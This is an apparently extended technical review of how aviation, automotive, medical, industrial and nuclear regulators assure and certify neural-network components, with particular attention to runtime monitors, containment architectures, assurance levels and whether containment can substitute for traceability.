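Bloomfield and Rushby argued in 2024 that assurance should minimise trust in learned components and guard them with simpler systems. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) restates this as a preference for "safe use of AI" over "safe AI". In their view, testing alone is not enough for a critical system, because engineers also need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties that matter. Engineers can know this about conventional software but not about a trained network, so they should treat the network as an untrusted black box and check it from outside while it runs.

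Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the guard may need to perceive the world too. They accept a learned guard if it is diverse and "demonstrably more reliable" than what it monitors. This condition is demanding, because a developer who had a more reliable obstacle detector would presumably use it as the main one. It makes most sense when the guard has an easier task, such as deciding whether anything solid is ahead without identifying it.

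*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which measured shared errors, concludes that reliability has to come from better individual models or from tying their answers to outside information, not from consensus. In the formula for undetected failures, halving the network's failure rate helps as much as halving the monitor's miss rate, if the other rate stays the same. If a learned guard catches only a third of the errors, improving the network itself may take less work than improving the guard.

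*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes a compromise. Engineers would still derive the monitor and its power to intervene from formal specifications, but a language model could predict what is likely to happen next, such as braking when a pedestrian stands near a crossing. If the prediction is unreliable, the monitor discards it and goes back to conventional checking. As long as a prediction can only bring an intervention forward, a bad one causes false alarms but no extra misses. The paper reports no measurements, and Ferrando notes that language models may be too slow for driving.

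Bloomfield and Rushby have the stronger case if a conventional guard can observe the hazard, as a satellite receiver can when an aircraft drifts off the centreline. When the hazard is a missed obstacle, the available sensors and programs are usually all fallible, and some trust in learned perception seems unavoidable.

### Does unfamiliarity predict error?

A detector of unfamiliar inputs does not check the network's answer. It estimates whether the input resembles the training data, on the theory that a network is more likely to be wrong about something new. The theory is sound as far as it goes, but a detector can be good at its own job and still miss most errors. Suppose a network processes 100,000 images:

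| Images | Number | Network errors | Images flagged | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 | 180 |
| Familiar | 98,000 | 490 | 4,900 | About 25 |
| All | 100,000 | 690 | 6,700 | About 205 |

The network is wrong 20 times as often on unfamiliar images, and the detector flags 90 per cent of them. The detector still misses 70 per cent of the network's errors, because most errors occur on images that look ordinary. Only 3 per cent of its alarms coincide with an error.

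Real detectors also perform much worse on some kinds of novelty than on others. OpenOOD v1.5, a public benchmark that Zhang, Yang and colleagues released in 2023, measures the chance that a detector ranks an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. With networks trained on a thousand categories of photograph, the best methods scored about 95 per cent on plainly different images but only around 80 per cent on images that resembled the training categories. Newer detectors may do better, but an unusual vehicle on a taxiway is more like the images in the harder test.

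Jaeger and colleagues (2023) compared methods for predicting when an image classifier will be wrong, whatever the cause. The simplest method, using the probability the network assigns to its top answer, performed best overall in their tests. Specialised detectors of unfamiliar inputs did not beat it. This gives some support for using a classifier's confidence as a warning, but it doesn't help when an object detector fails to report a cart.

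Cofer's taxiing aircraft did not depend on its detector of unfamiliar images to stay on the runway, and that seems about the right amount of trust. Such a detector can trigger a slowdown in fog that was missing from the training data, but a developer who claims it has a low miss rate should measure that rate on the network's errors, not on a collection of strange images.

### People as monitors

A pilot watching the taxiway can act as an independent monitor because the pilot doesn't share the network's sensors or training. The main weakness is attention. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people with other tasks caught only about a third of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant. They caught about 80 per cent when its reliability kept changing, and also did well when monitoring was their only task. At the lower rate, a pilot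 watching the obstacle network would miss one failure in about 1,500 hours.

The fatal collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 involved the same combination of errors. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before impact.

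People may monitor a network less well as it becomes more reliable. If a network fails once in 1,000 hours, a pilot who taxis for 15 minutes on each of 400 flights a year would see it fail about once in ten years. If the developer cuts the failure rate tenfold, most pilots will never see a failure. They will probably be more likely to miss one if it happens, so the safety gain is likely to be smaller than tenfold.

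## What authorities have accepted so far

The clearest case of an aviation authority accepting evidence about a neural network is Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser, a compact network that suggests the best cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and a controller normally has to clear any change of altitude, so bad advice is more likely to waste fuel than to endanger the aircraft. Collins deliberately chose a low-risk function, at level D, as a first trial.

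Bezzecchi and colleagues recount that the FAA handled it through an Issue Paper, a document that records a new certification question and the answer the agency and the applicant agree on. Collins began with a white paper that described:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure and settings
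- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA then approved an Issue Paper setting out how this evidence could satisfy the rules. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. The assurance required for the network was not reduced, even though the network was only one part of a larger piece of software.

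The FAA accepted a method of compliance, which comes before the approval of a product. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, do not report any aircraft flying with the network. The case also did not test what could replace tracing inside a model, because tracing at level D does not extend to the model's internals. It therefore supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that existing processes can certify new machine-learning algorithms.

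An Issue Paper also settles only one applicant's question. Bezzecchi and colleagues want authorities to publish more detailed papers for common uses of AI, so other companies can see what to expect.

### European approvals expected by the end of 2025

EASA first wrote general guidance and has since applied it to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra rules for features that existing rules do not cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is an EASA special condition for small aeroplanes. It comes with no means of compliance and refers applicants to the agency's first concept paper for advice.

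Daedalean's traffic detection project seems to have come closest to approval. It uses a network to find other aircraft in camera images and shows them to the pilot. The company aimed for level C and applied for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Daedalean applies |
| April 2022 | The FAA issues an Issue Paper, and EASA issues its equivalent, a Certification Review Item |
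| 2023 | Daedalean's original target for certification |
| June 2025 | The authorities have completed two of four audits, and certification is due by the end of the year |
| October 2025 | No authority has yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation |
| September 2026 | EASA summarises its work on AI without naming an approved product |

The first three dates come from Daedalean and the audit count from AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025). The October entry comes from AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots. The audits normally cover planning, development, verification and final review, in that order. After two audits, verification would therefore still have remained, including the coverage objectives that suit neural networks poorly.

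Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that EASA expected its first formal approvals by the end of that year. There is no public sign that it granted any. EASA's September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities lists concept papers, a proposed rule and research projects, but no approvals. EASA could have granted one without announcing it, but it would have had good reason to mention its first approval in that paper.

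In July 2026 EASA approved a system that warns pilots of a runway overrun on Embraer's E2 jets, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026). The system uses the aircraft's speed, mass, flap setting and braking capacity and the state of the runway to work out whether enough runway remains. Conventional software can do this calculation, and the article doesn't mention machine learning. The approval is therefore not evidence about learned systems, although Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the earliest AI applications might be systems of this kind.

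EASA was still looking at demonstrations that September. Ryan reports that it chose ten finalists from 50 entries for an "AI Olympics" at its conference, where attendees voted on the medals. One finalist helps crews organise information and compare options, and another helps engineers with certification paperwork. Paperwork tools may reach users sooner, because EASA's September paper suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

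### The runway-sign reader at levels D and C

The most detailed public attempt to meet DO-178C with a neural network is the sign reader from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center. No authority ruled on it, but the researchers went through the standard's objectives one by one, so other engineers can check their reasoning.

In the level D study, Dmitriev and colleagues treated the training images as part of the high-level requirements and had people review them for accuracy and consistency. They sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement each group covered, which linked the requirements to the tests. Tracing the software requirements to the system requirements was easier than it would be in a real project because one set served as both, so they counted that objective as met automatically.

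Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, then took on the level C version, which can brake the aircraft when the pilot ignores a sign. They added a second network and a monitor:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one step | Faster R-CNN, which proposes locations first and then classifies them |
| Layers in its main part | 19 | 50 |
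| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people built the two networks. The monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. The researchers therefore argue that each network needs only level D assurance, although the whole system is level C.

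They examined 23 objectives that level C adds to level D, leaving out source code and other work that machine learning hardly affects. They report meeting 14 directly, covering four by testing the model instead of the final object code, and justifying five by the architecture. The objectives that cause most trouble for a network came out like this:

| Objective | What the study offered |
|---|---|
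| Write low-level requirements | The trained network itself counts as the low-level requirements |
| Show that they comply with the high-level requirements | Tests of the network |
| Identify derived low-level requirements for the safety assessment | Two networks and a monitor |
| Trace low-level requirements to high-level ones | Two networks and a monitor |
| Cover the low-level requirements with tests | Two networks and a monitor |
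| Achieve statement coverage | Two networks and a monitor |
| Show that the object code complies with the low-level requirements | Tests of the model on a development computer |
| Check how software parts exchange data and control | Conventional analysis, which was outside the study |

According to this table, the architecture justifies four objectives, not five. The fifth seems to be the one in the last row, but by the researchers' own analysis, traditional methods could meet it.

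For the four, the study replaces the missing evidence with an argument that each network will catch the other's mistakes. Nobody identified the derived requirements or traced the weights. The argument depends on how often both networks make the same mistake, which the study did not measure.

The researchers chose the monitor's threshold to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, not to achieve a given rate of undetected errors. The monitor divides the area where the two reported boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and accepts any result of at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size can therefore be offset sideways by about half their width and still pass. The reported standard deviation of the results, 0.54, must also be a mistake, because values between 0 and 1 with the reported mean of 0.66 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47.

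Marking an output as invalid is safe only if the aircraft can do without that output. If the networks disagree about a "do not enter" sign, the system does not brake, so a pilot who has overlooked the sign gets no help.

The study is stronger on data. The researchers tagged each image with the data requirements it met and built a tool, DataTrace, that shows which requirements have few images. But those requirements cover distances of only 10 to 16 metres, while the system requirement carried over from the first study was to recognise signs up to 75 metres away. The data requirements also list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. These give 1,296 possible combinations, far more than the 500 images in the first network's data set. A chart that counts each condition separately would not show which combinations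 are missing.

An authority might also reject the central step. EASA does not currently allow a lower assurance level for items inside a machine-learning constituent. If it treated the two networks and the monitor as one constituent, both networks would need level C, and the four objectives would again be unresolved. However, the researchers found no counterpart to any of the four in the 2023 version of EASA's guidance, although the 2024 version does cover derived requirements. An applicant who followed EASA's guidance instead of DO-178C might therefore not have to trace the network's low-level requirements.

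The method went no higher than level C. Dmitriev and colleagues left the version that guides a pilotless aircraft, at level B or A, for future work.

### A helicopter function with numerical limits

*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis done with Leonardo Helicopters, assesses a system that helps align a helicopter with the runway, using a network that predicts changes in the helicopter's path. Because the network's output is a number, Dalla Corte proposes measuring the exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is larger than a set limit.

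The exceedance rate is more useful for safety than an average error. If 999 predictions are off by 1 metre and one is off by 200, the average error is only about 1.2 metres, but one prediction in 1,000 exceeds a 10-metre limit. The thesis combines requirements on overall performance, local performance and how much error the operation can tolerate. It leaves the conversion to a failure probability per flight hour for later work, so its results cannot yet be compared directly with aviation's failure categories.

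### Road vehicles and the safety case

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in road vehicle electronics, calls for tracing safety requirements to design and tests. For automated driving, however, developers and authorities have come to rely more on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a standard for such safety cases, in 2020 and released a third edition in 2023. It sets no required failure rate and no fixed development process. It lists hazards and weaknesses, including gaps in training data, that the developer must address or give reasons for dismissing, and it calls for an independent assessment. Developers must also choose indicators to monitor in service. For example, if a safety case relies on the vehicle detecting cyclists at 50 metres, repeated detections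 at shorter distances would show that the argument no longer holds.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, drew on UL 4600 for its own framework. In April 2025 it announced that it had completed its safety case for the motorway between Dallas and Houston, and it began driverless deliveries soon afterwards. At the time, neither federal nor Texas law required an authority to approve the driving system before launch. Within weeks Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. This example shows that a company can use a safety case to decide on a launch, but not that a regulator found the argument convincing.

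ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is more specific about the learned component. It connects ISO 26262 with ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera misled by low sun. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage the data throughout its life and build an assurance argument, but they do not have to explain individual weights. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO must later replace or withdraw.

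In Europe, an authority must approve the vehicle. United Nations Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety documents and test the car on a track and on public roads, whether or not its software is learned. Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot on this basis in December 2021, for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour and with a driver ready to take over. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules planned to vote in June 2026 on broader rules for automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests and monitoring in service.

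The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles and, as adopted in 2022, limited them to small series. It suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. Human drivers in the United States cause about 2.7 deaths in that time, assuming the 2013 national rate and an average speed of 25 miles an hour. Demonstrating the European target at 95 per cent confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 4,000 hours a year, would need five years to accumulate those hours, so an authority that approves a vehicle before release has to rely mostly on other evidence in the safety case.

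The target equals the overall rate from which aviation derived its limit of one in a billion for each failure condition. The larger difference is that a car maker can offset a weakness in one situation with better performance in another, while an aircraft manufacturer has to meet the limit for every failure condition.

### Medical devices and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised far more machine-learning products than any aviation authority. Its public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025. Most of these devices help a clinician, often by marking or measuring something in a scan, and most reached the market after their manufacturers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device.

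IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in April 2018, is a harder case because no specialist checks its result. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient. Abràmoff and colleagues tested it in a trial at ten clinics, with targets fixed in advance:

| | Patients | Correct | Rate | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild damage | 198 | 173 | 87.4% | 85% |
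| Mild damage or none | 621 | 556 | 89.5% | 82.5% |

The trial compared the system's results with careful readings by specialists, on patients like those it would serve, so nobody needed to trace its weights to requirements. The system still missed one in eight patients who should have been referred. This is acceptable for screening because many patients would otherwise have had no examination at all, and a later examination can catch damage that the first missed. A later check could not make up for a missed warning to an aircraft on a collision course.

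The international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, still calls for tracing system requirements to software requirements, tests and risk control measures. Like level D in aviation, this tracing treats the model as a unit and can be done without looking inside it.

The FDA's most distinctive practice is approving changes to a device before the developer makes them. Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the developer describes the changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission.

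Suppose the maker of a retinal screening system plans to retrain it for a second type of camera. The plan might require a new test set from that camera, at least 85 per cent detection on it and no significant loss on the original camera. If the retrained model detects only 82 per cent, the maker can't release it under the plan. Such a plan partly replaces one use of tracing, which is to show what a change affects. It specifies in advance how to retest the whole model, because it doesn't identify which behaviour retraining will leave unchanged. Aviation could adopt the idea for low-criticality systems, where a full retest is practical.

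### Industrial and nuclear systems

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, recommends tracing between software requirements and design, more strongly at its two highest safety levels. Its 2010 edition also marks AI as "not recommended" for one narrow use, correcting faults, at every level but the lowest. It gives developers little help with other uses of AI.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, sorts AI into three classes by how well engineers can assure its safety. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. They are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and methods for showing that it has them. No adequate methods are known for Class III. A network as small as the altitude alert might fit Class I, while a perception network would be Class II at best.

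The report also grades how the AI is used. Suppose a network plans the movements of a factory robot and a conventional light curtain stops the robot whenever a person comes near. The network is not part of the safety function, but it may affect safety indirectly if it repeatedly sends the robot towards people, because the curtain then has to act more often. If the network replaced the curtain, it would need much stronger evidence.

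TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a product could meet. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. European law will also become stricter in January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation begins to require that an outside body assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

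Nuclear regulators have been even more cautious. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. They did not expect nuclear-specific AI standards soon, and advised developers to start from existing safety engineering. Because engineers cannot fully predict how an AI component will fail, the regulators favour designs in which the rest of the plant can tolerate its failure. The principles give guidance on what to consider and do not approve any learned system for shutting down a reactor.

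### How far the cases carry over

| Case | Possible effect of an error | What else limits the harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise-level adviser | Minor | The pilot and the controller | The FAA accepted the method |
| Traffic detection | Major | The pilot also looks out | No approval announced by EASA |
| Sign reader that can brake | Major | The pilot, a second network and a monitor | None sought |
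| Motorway lane keeping | Fatal | Limited speed and a driver on call | Germany approved it |
| Driverless truck | Fatal | The truck's own backup systems | The company decided |
| Retinal screening | Late treatment | Later examinations | The FDA authorised it |

These cases are good evidence that authorities will accept measured performance and data records without a trace into the model, at least when something else limits the harm. They are little evidence that authorities would do so at levels A and B, where an error could kill before a person has time to act. Germany's approval is the closest case to those levels, because an error on a motorway can be fatal. But a car can usually slow to a stop if its driver doesn't respond, which an aircraft in flight cannot do.

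Authorities have also mostly assumed that the human safeguards work. They accepted the pilot using the cruise-level adviser and the driver of the motorway car as part of the design, but people often monitor reliable automation poorly. Service records could show how well these safeguards work, as they have begun to for driverless taxis. Learned systems on certified civil aircraft have hardly any service record yet.

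## Whether containment can take the place of traceability

Authorities have so far accepted learned systems mainly where something outside the model limits the harm. Run-time assurance builds that limit into the aircraft. If its trusted monitor and recovery function work, a developer might not need to trace the network. ASTM's standard for run-time assurance is based on this idea, but EASA accepts containment only as a supplement to other evidence about the network. Researchers funded by the FAA are trying a third approach, which is to argue directly for the properties that tracing supports.

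### The argument for substitution

Suppose again that a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The argument for putting containment in place of tracing runs as follows:

1. The aircraft must hardly ever leave the taxiway.
2. The monitor selects recovery before the aircraft reaches the edge, whatever the network outputs.
3. The recovery function then stops the aircraft on the taxiway.
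4. Developers can trace the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to requirements in the usual way.
5. The claim about leaving the taxiway therefore doesn't depend on the network, and tracing the network would add nothing to it.

The argument is sound if steps 2 to 4 hold, but its conclusion covers only the hazard named in step 1. The developer needs a similar argument for every other hazard the network could cause.

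ASTM expects F3269 to provide a way to accept functions that have been hard to certify by traditional methods. Developers derive requirements for the trusted parts from the standard, write them into the specification of the larger system and verify them there. Slides by Cofer describe a further goal for the 2017 edition, which was for the FAA to agree that a manufacturer with a good enough monitor and architecture could keep changing the complex function without recertifying the aircraft. ASTM wrote the standard with uncrewed aircraft in mind and notes that some uses may not fit the architecture.

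### Safety risk mitigation in EASA's guidance

EASA expects that engineers will not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough. Under Objective SRM-01 in Issue 02 of its concept paper, the developer therefore checks for gaps in learning assurance and in explainability, the ability to give people useful information about how a system reached its output. If the gaps leave too much risk, the developer adds protection under Objective SRM-02, such as a monitor that disables the network's output and hands over to a conventional backup, or a switch that lets the crew turn off a distracting function. The more critical the component and the more authority it has, the more likely it is to need such protection.

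The hardware could be identical to that of an F3269 system, but EASA gives it a smaller role. Mitigation can make up for learning-assurance and explainability objectives that the developer has only partly met, but not for gaps in the safety assessment.

Suppose the runway finder's network is too large for a useful bound on its errors with new data. A monitor that compares the network's answer with the satellite position could help make up for the missing bound. But if the developer never worked out what happens when the network picks the wrong one of two parallel runways, a monitor could not replace that analysis. This restriction makes sense because the safety assessment identifies the failures a monitor has to catch. Without that assessment, the developer might build a monitor that checks the height of the approach but not which runway the aircraft is approaching.

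Issue 02 also bars any reduction in assurance level for items inside a machine-learning constituent. Developers are most likely to dispute this part of EASA's position, because conventional items get such reductions.

### How architecture lowers the level of conventional items

For aircraft, EASA names ARP4754B and its companion on safety assessment, ARP4761, as the standards for assigning levels. Engineers start from a failure and list the combinations of errors that could cause it. If an error in one item is enough, that item needs the full level. If errors in two independent items would have to occur together, the engineers can choose between two arrangements:

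| Worst effect of the failure | One item alone | One item keeps the full level | Both items get a lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A, and at least C | B and B |
| Hazardous | B | B, and at least D | C and C |

No item may have a lower level than its own errors would require if they occurred alone. The items must also be independent in what they do and in how they were developed, so that one mistake does not end up in both. Dmitriev and colleagues used the same reasoning one level down to argue for a level C sign reader made from two level D networks and a monitor.

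Level C software may contain errors, but the arrangement is acceptable because an accident would require one error in the level C item and another in the level A item. That reasoning does not depend on whether a person wrote the software or a training program produced it, so a developer can fairly ask why a network shouldn't be treated the same way.

EASA cites too little experience and too few accepted methods, the same reasons it gives for its caps. The evidence behind "level C" also differs between conventional programs and networks. Level C means that reviewers have traced a conventional program's source code and testers have run every statement, while for a network it means data records and measured performance. Engineers learned to trust the pairing of A with C through experience with traced software.

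These objections are strong against a pair of networks, which often make the same mistakes. They are weaker against a network paired with a conventional monitor that uses a different sensor, because the monitor is fully traced to its requirements and probably shares fewer causes of failure with the network.

Accepting containment in place of traceability would still treat networks more leniently than conventional software. A conventional program whose errors could contribute to a catastrophe must meet level C, with all the records that level requires, even when a level A monitor checks it. ASTM would let a developer use a function that has no such records. An authority could therefore apply the conventional rule equally to networks and still reject the substitution.

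If authorities applied the conventional rule, a network at level C, the highest level currently allowed, could be used with a level A monitor in a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

It is not clear whether Issue 02 already permits this. EASA wants engineers to assign levels down to the constituent, and lets constituents in one system have different levels. If the conventional monitor is outside the constituent, the drop from A to C happens at the constituent's boundary, and the ban on reductions inside the constituent does not clearly cover it. Bezzecchi and colleagues read the rule more strictly, saying that a learned element gets no credit for being part of a larger system and that a developer may not assume it is less critical than the system around it. An applicant who relied on the looser reading would be wise to get EASA's agreement before building anything.

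### What the newer European proposals change

The proposed Issue 03 does seem to allow lower levels, but on the basis of net safety benefit rather than containment. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a blog post about Issue 03's opening chapters, a system that makes operations safer overall could have its level reduced by one. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures, and no system could go below a set minimum.

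This credit depends on how many accidents the system prevents. A traffic detector that helps pilots avoid many collisions might earn it without a monitor, while a network that only saves fuel might not, even if it is well contained. Containment could still help indirectly, because a monitor that blocks harmful errors improves the balance of benefit and harm.

The post also reports that developers would always have to carry out the full safety assessment, so mitigation still could not replace it. EASA mentions no change to assurance levels in its announcement of the proposed issue, and the final text may differ.

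NPA 2025-07, the proposed rules, keeps safety risk mitigation as one element of the framework. EASA told Halldale that the level of safety impact would adjust the assurance requirements "as with classical systems", which could be read as allowing the conventional rule. However, a summary by 120magl lists systems with catastrophic failure potential among the exclusions. If the final rules apply that exclusion to the whole system, even a level A monitor would not bring a contained network back into scope. The planned second proposal is more likely to resolve this, because it will connect the framework to the existing rules under which engineers assign levels.

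### The FAA's position

The FAA has no general rule on whether containment can replace traceability and considers applications individually. The Collins cruise-level adviser received no reduction in assurance requirements, but its risk was too low to test whether a trusted monitor can justify a reduction for a more critical function.

The agency's general approach could support either side. It prefers existing methods where they are adequate, and giving credit for architecture is an existing method. But an applicant who offered only a monitor would have no evidence of most of the six characteristics the agency wants demonstrated on the deployed model.

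### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are also considering a different basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. In place of DO-178C's long list of objectives, the applicant argues that the product has three Overarching Properties, which Holloway set out for NASA in 2019:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
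- Correctness: the implementation does what its defined behaviour calls for, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Innocuity addresses the concern behind the search for unintended function, but it is more permissive. DO-178C requires the developer to remove the forgotten line that silenced the altitude alert whenever the selected altitude was zero, or to write a requirement for it. Innocuity would let the developer keep the line without a requirement after showing that it does no unacceptable harm. This seems a more realistic standard for a network, whose unintended behaviour has no separate line to remove.

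### The runway-alignment study

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway after touchdown. The FAA funded the work, but it does not represent FAA policy. The group had already tried the approach on a level D system and chose level A to test it harder.

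Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed three separate perception units. In each unit, a filter removes images unlike the training data, and a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. The flight management computer combines the three results and commands the autopilot. The study covers two versions, one with a person who can override the autopilot and one with nobody supervising.

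For each property, Paul and colleagues wrote a claim and the premises that would support it. For intent, the premises are that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and that the development data suit the operating conditions. For correctness, they are that the training process is sound, and that both the trained and the installed network are tested on data that the development team has not used.

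Innocuity was harder, because engineers cannot always pick out the parts of a network and trace them to requirements. The researchers replaced the parts with failure conditions:

1. A failure condition is any behaviour of the component that could contribute to an unacceptable effect on the aircraft. An ordinary wrong answer to a normal image counts.
2. A safety assessment identifies all of these failure conditions.
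3. A requirement on the component or on the equipment after it mitigates each one.
4. No part of the component can therefore have an unacceptable effect.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to prove, for real-world systems, that every failure condition has been identified. Step 3 reintroduces containment, because nothing inside a perception unit can detect a wrong answer to a normal image. Innocuity for a network is therefore partly a containment argument, while intent and correctness add the evidence about the network that containment leaves out.

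The example requirements are less convincing than the argument. The training-data requirement asks for variations covering "all known" changes in the input that could affect the output, which leaves out unknown ones. The perception requirement tells the unit to compute the angle to the runway but sets no limit on the error, so a tester could not use it to fail an inaccurate network. It also omits the distance from the centreline.

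The main protection against a wrong answer is a requirement that the flight management computer announce that it cannot determine the aircraft's position if all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row. Read literally, this requirement would not catch two networks that made the same mistake. That could well happen at night, when the example network's error score was four to six times its score in the other conditions. All of the network's images came from one simulated camera on the right wing, so they don't show how often networks using the other two cameras would err together.

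A more serious problem is that the study's hazard table rates loss of the steering data as catastrophic, the same as misleading data. When the computer reports a failure, misleading data becomes missing data. A pilot might then take over, but the unsupervised version needs some other way to steer.

Paul and colleagues present the work as a foundation. They leave open how to define abnormal images well enough to build the filter, how to assign a failure probability to a network, how to test whether data are representative, and how to detect a network's failures in flight. Their argument sets out what an applicant would have to prove at level A, but they did not assemble the evidence for each premise, so the study does not show that such a proof is possible.

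### Containment and the four jobs of tracing

Containment does not show that every requirement is implemented, which is the first of tracing's four purposes. If the taxiing network output random numbers, the monitor would stop the aircraft repeatedly, the aircraft would stay on the taxiway, and all five steps of the substitution argument would still hold. The developer needs separate evidence, such as measured performance, that the network can steer.

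Containment helps most against unintended function, but only for the hazards that the monitor covers. For example, a network steering an aircraft could learn to weave a few metres from side to side in bright sunlight. The aircraft might never reach the monitor's trip point, yet a cabin attendant standing in the aisle could fall and break a wrist. The monitor would have worked as designed, but it had no limit on how fast the steering could move because nobody had listed violent steering as a hazard.

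Containment also gives no measure of whether the developer has tested the network enough. It changes what needs thorough testing, because the safety claim now depends on the monitor detecting trouble and the recovery function dealing with it.

Retraining the network leaves the trusted code unchanged, which is an advantage, but it can change how often recovery is needed. Suppose the network steers wrongly once in 100 hours and recovery fails once in 1,000 attempts. The aircraft then leaves the taxiway once in 100,000 hours, which just meets the limit if leaving the taxiway counts as a major failure. If a new version steers better on average but goes wrong once in 10 hours, the aircraft would leave the taxiway once in 10,000 hours, ten times the allowed rate. An approval that covers future versions therefore has to limit how often recovery may be needed, and the developer has to test each version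 against that limit.

Much of the work of tracing moves to the trusted parts. For the taxiing aircraft, the new chain might begin like this:

| Item | Content | Traces up to |
|---|---|---|
| HAZ-2 | The aircraft leaves the taxiway. | Safety assessment |
| SAF-5 | The aircraft shall stay within 8 metres of the centreline. | HAZ-2 |
| ASM-1 | The aircraft moves sideways at no more than 1 metre a second. | Speed limiter and steering limits |
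| MON-1 | The monitor shall select recovery when the measured distance reaches 4.3 metres. | SAF-5, ASM-1 |
| REC-1 | The recovery function shall stop the aircraft within 3 seconds. | SAF-5 |

This chain is short enough for a reviewer to follow all of it. Its weak point is the list of hazards at the top, which may be incomplete. When reviewers trace a conventional program upward, they can find extra code because it traces to no requirement, but a hazard that nobody listed leaves nothing in the chain to find. If nobody had listed the cabin attendant's injury, every link in the table would still be correct.

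### The same steering function at two speeds

Whether containment can replace evidence about the network depends heavily on what happens after the monitor disconnects the network. Suppose the same network steers the aircraft while it taxis at 6 metres a second and while it slows from 60 metres a second after landing. In both cases, the monitor disconnects the network when the nose points 2 degrees away from the direction of the taxiway or runway, and the aircraft then brakes at 2 metres per second squared without correcting its direction.

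| | Taxiing | After landing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when the monitor acts | 6 m/s | 60 m/s |
| Time to stop | 3 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Distance to stop | 9 metres | 900 metres |
| Sideways movement while stopping | 0.3 metres | 31 metres |

Losing the network on the taxiway is a nuisance, because the aircraft stops almost where it is and waits for a tug or a pilot. Containment can replace traceability here, provided that the stopped aircraft does not block another. Engineers can test the recovery directly, since about 3,000 stops without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. They still need to know roughly how often the network goes wrong, but they can measure a rate of once in 100 hours.

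After landing, the same recovery function causes the accident it was meant to prevent. On a runway 45 metres wide, an aircraft that started on the centreline would cross the edge, 22.5 metres away, while still moving at about 32 metres a second. Blocking the network's output is no longer enough, because the aircraft still needs a correct steering command.

A simple backup may be able to hold the aircraft parallel to the runway using a gyroscope and the runway's known direction, without detecting the centreline. A heading error of 0.2 degrees would make the aircraft drift about 3 metres before it stops. If the backup took over when the aircraft was 5 metres from the centreline, the aircraft would end up about 8 metres away, still on the runway. The substitution argument would then work again, with this heading-hold program in place of the brakes.

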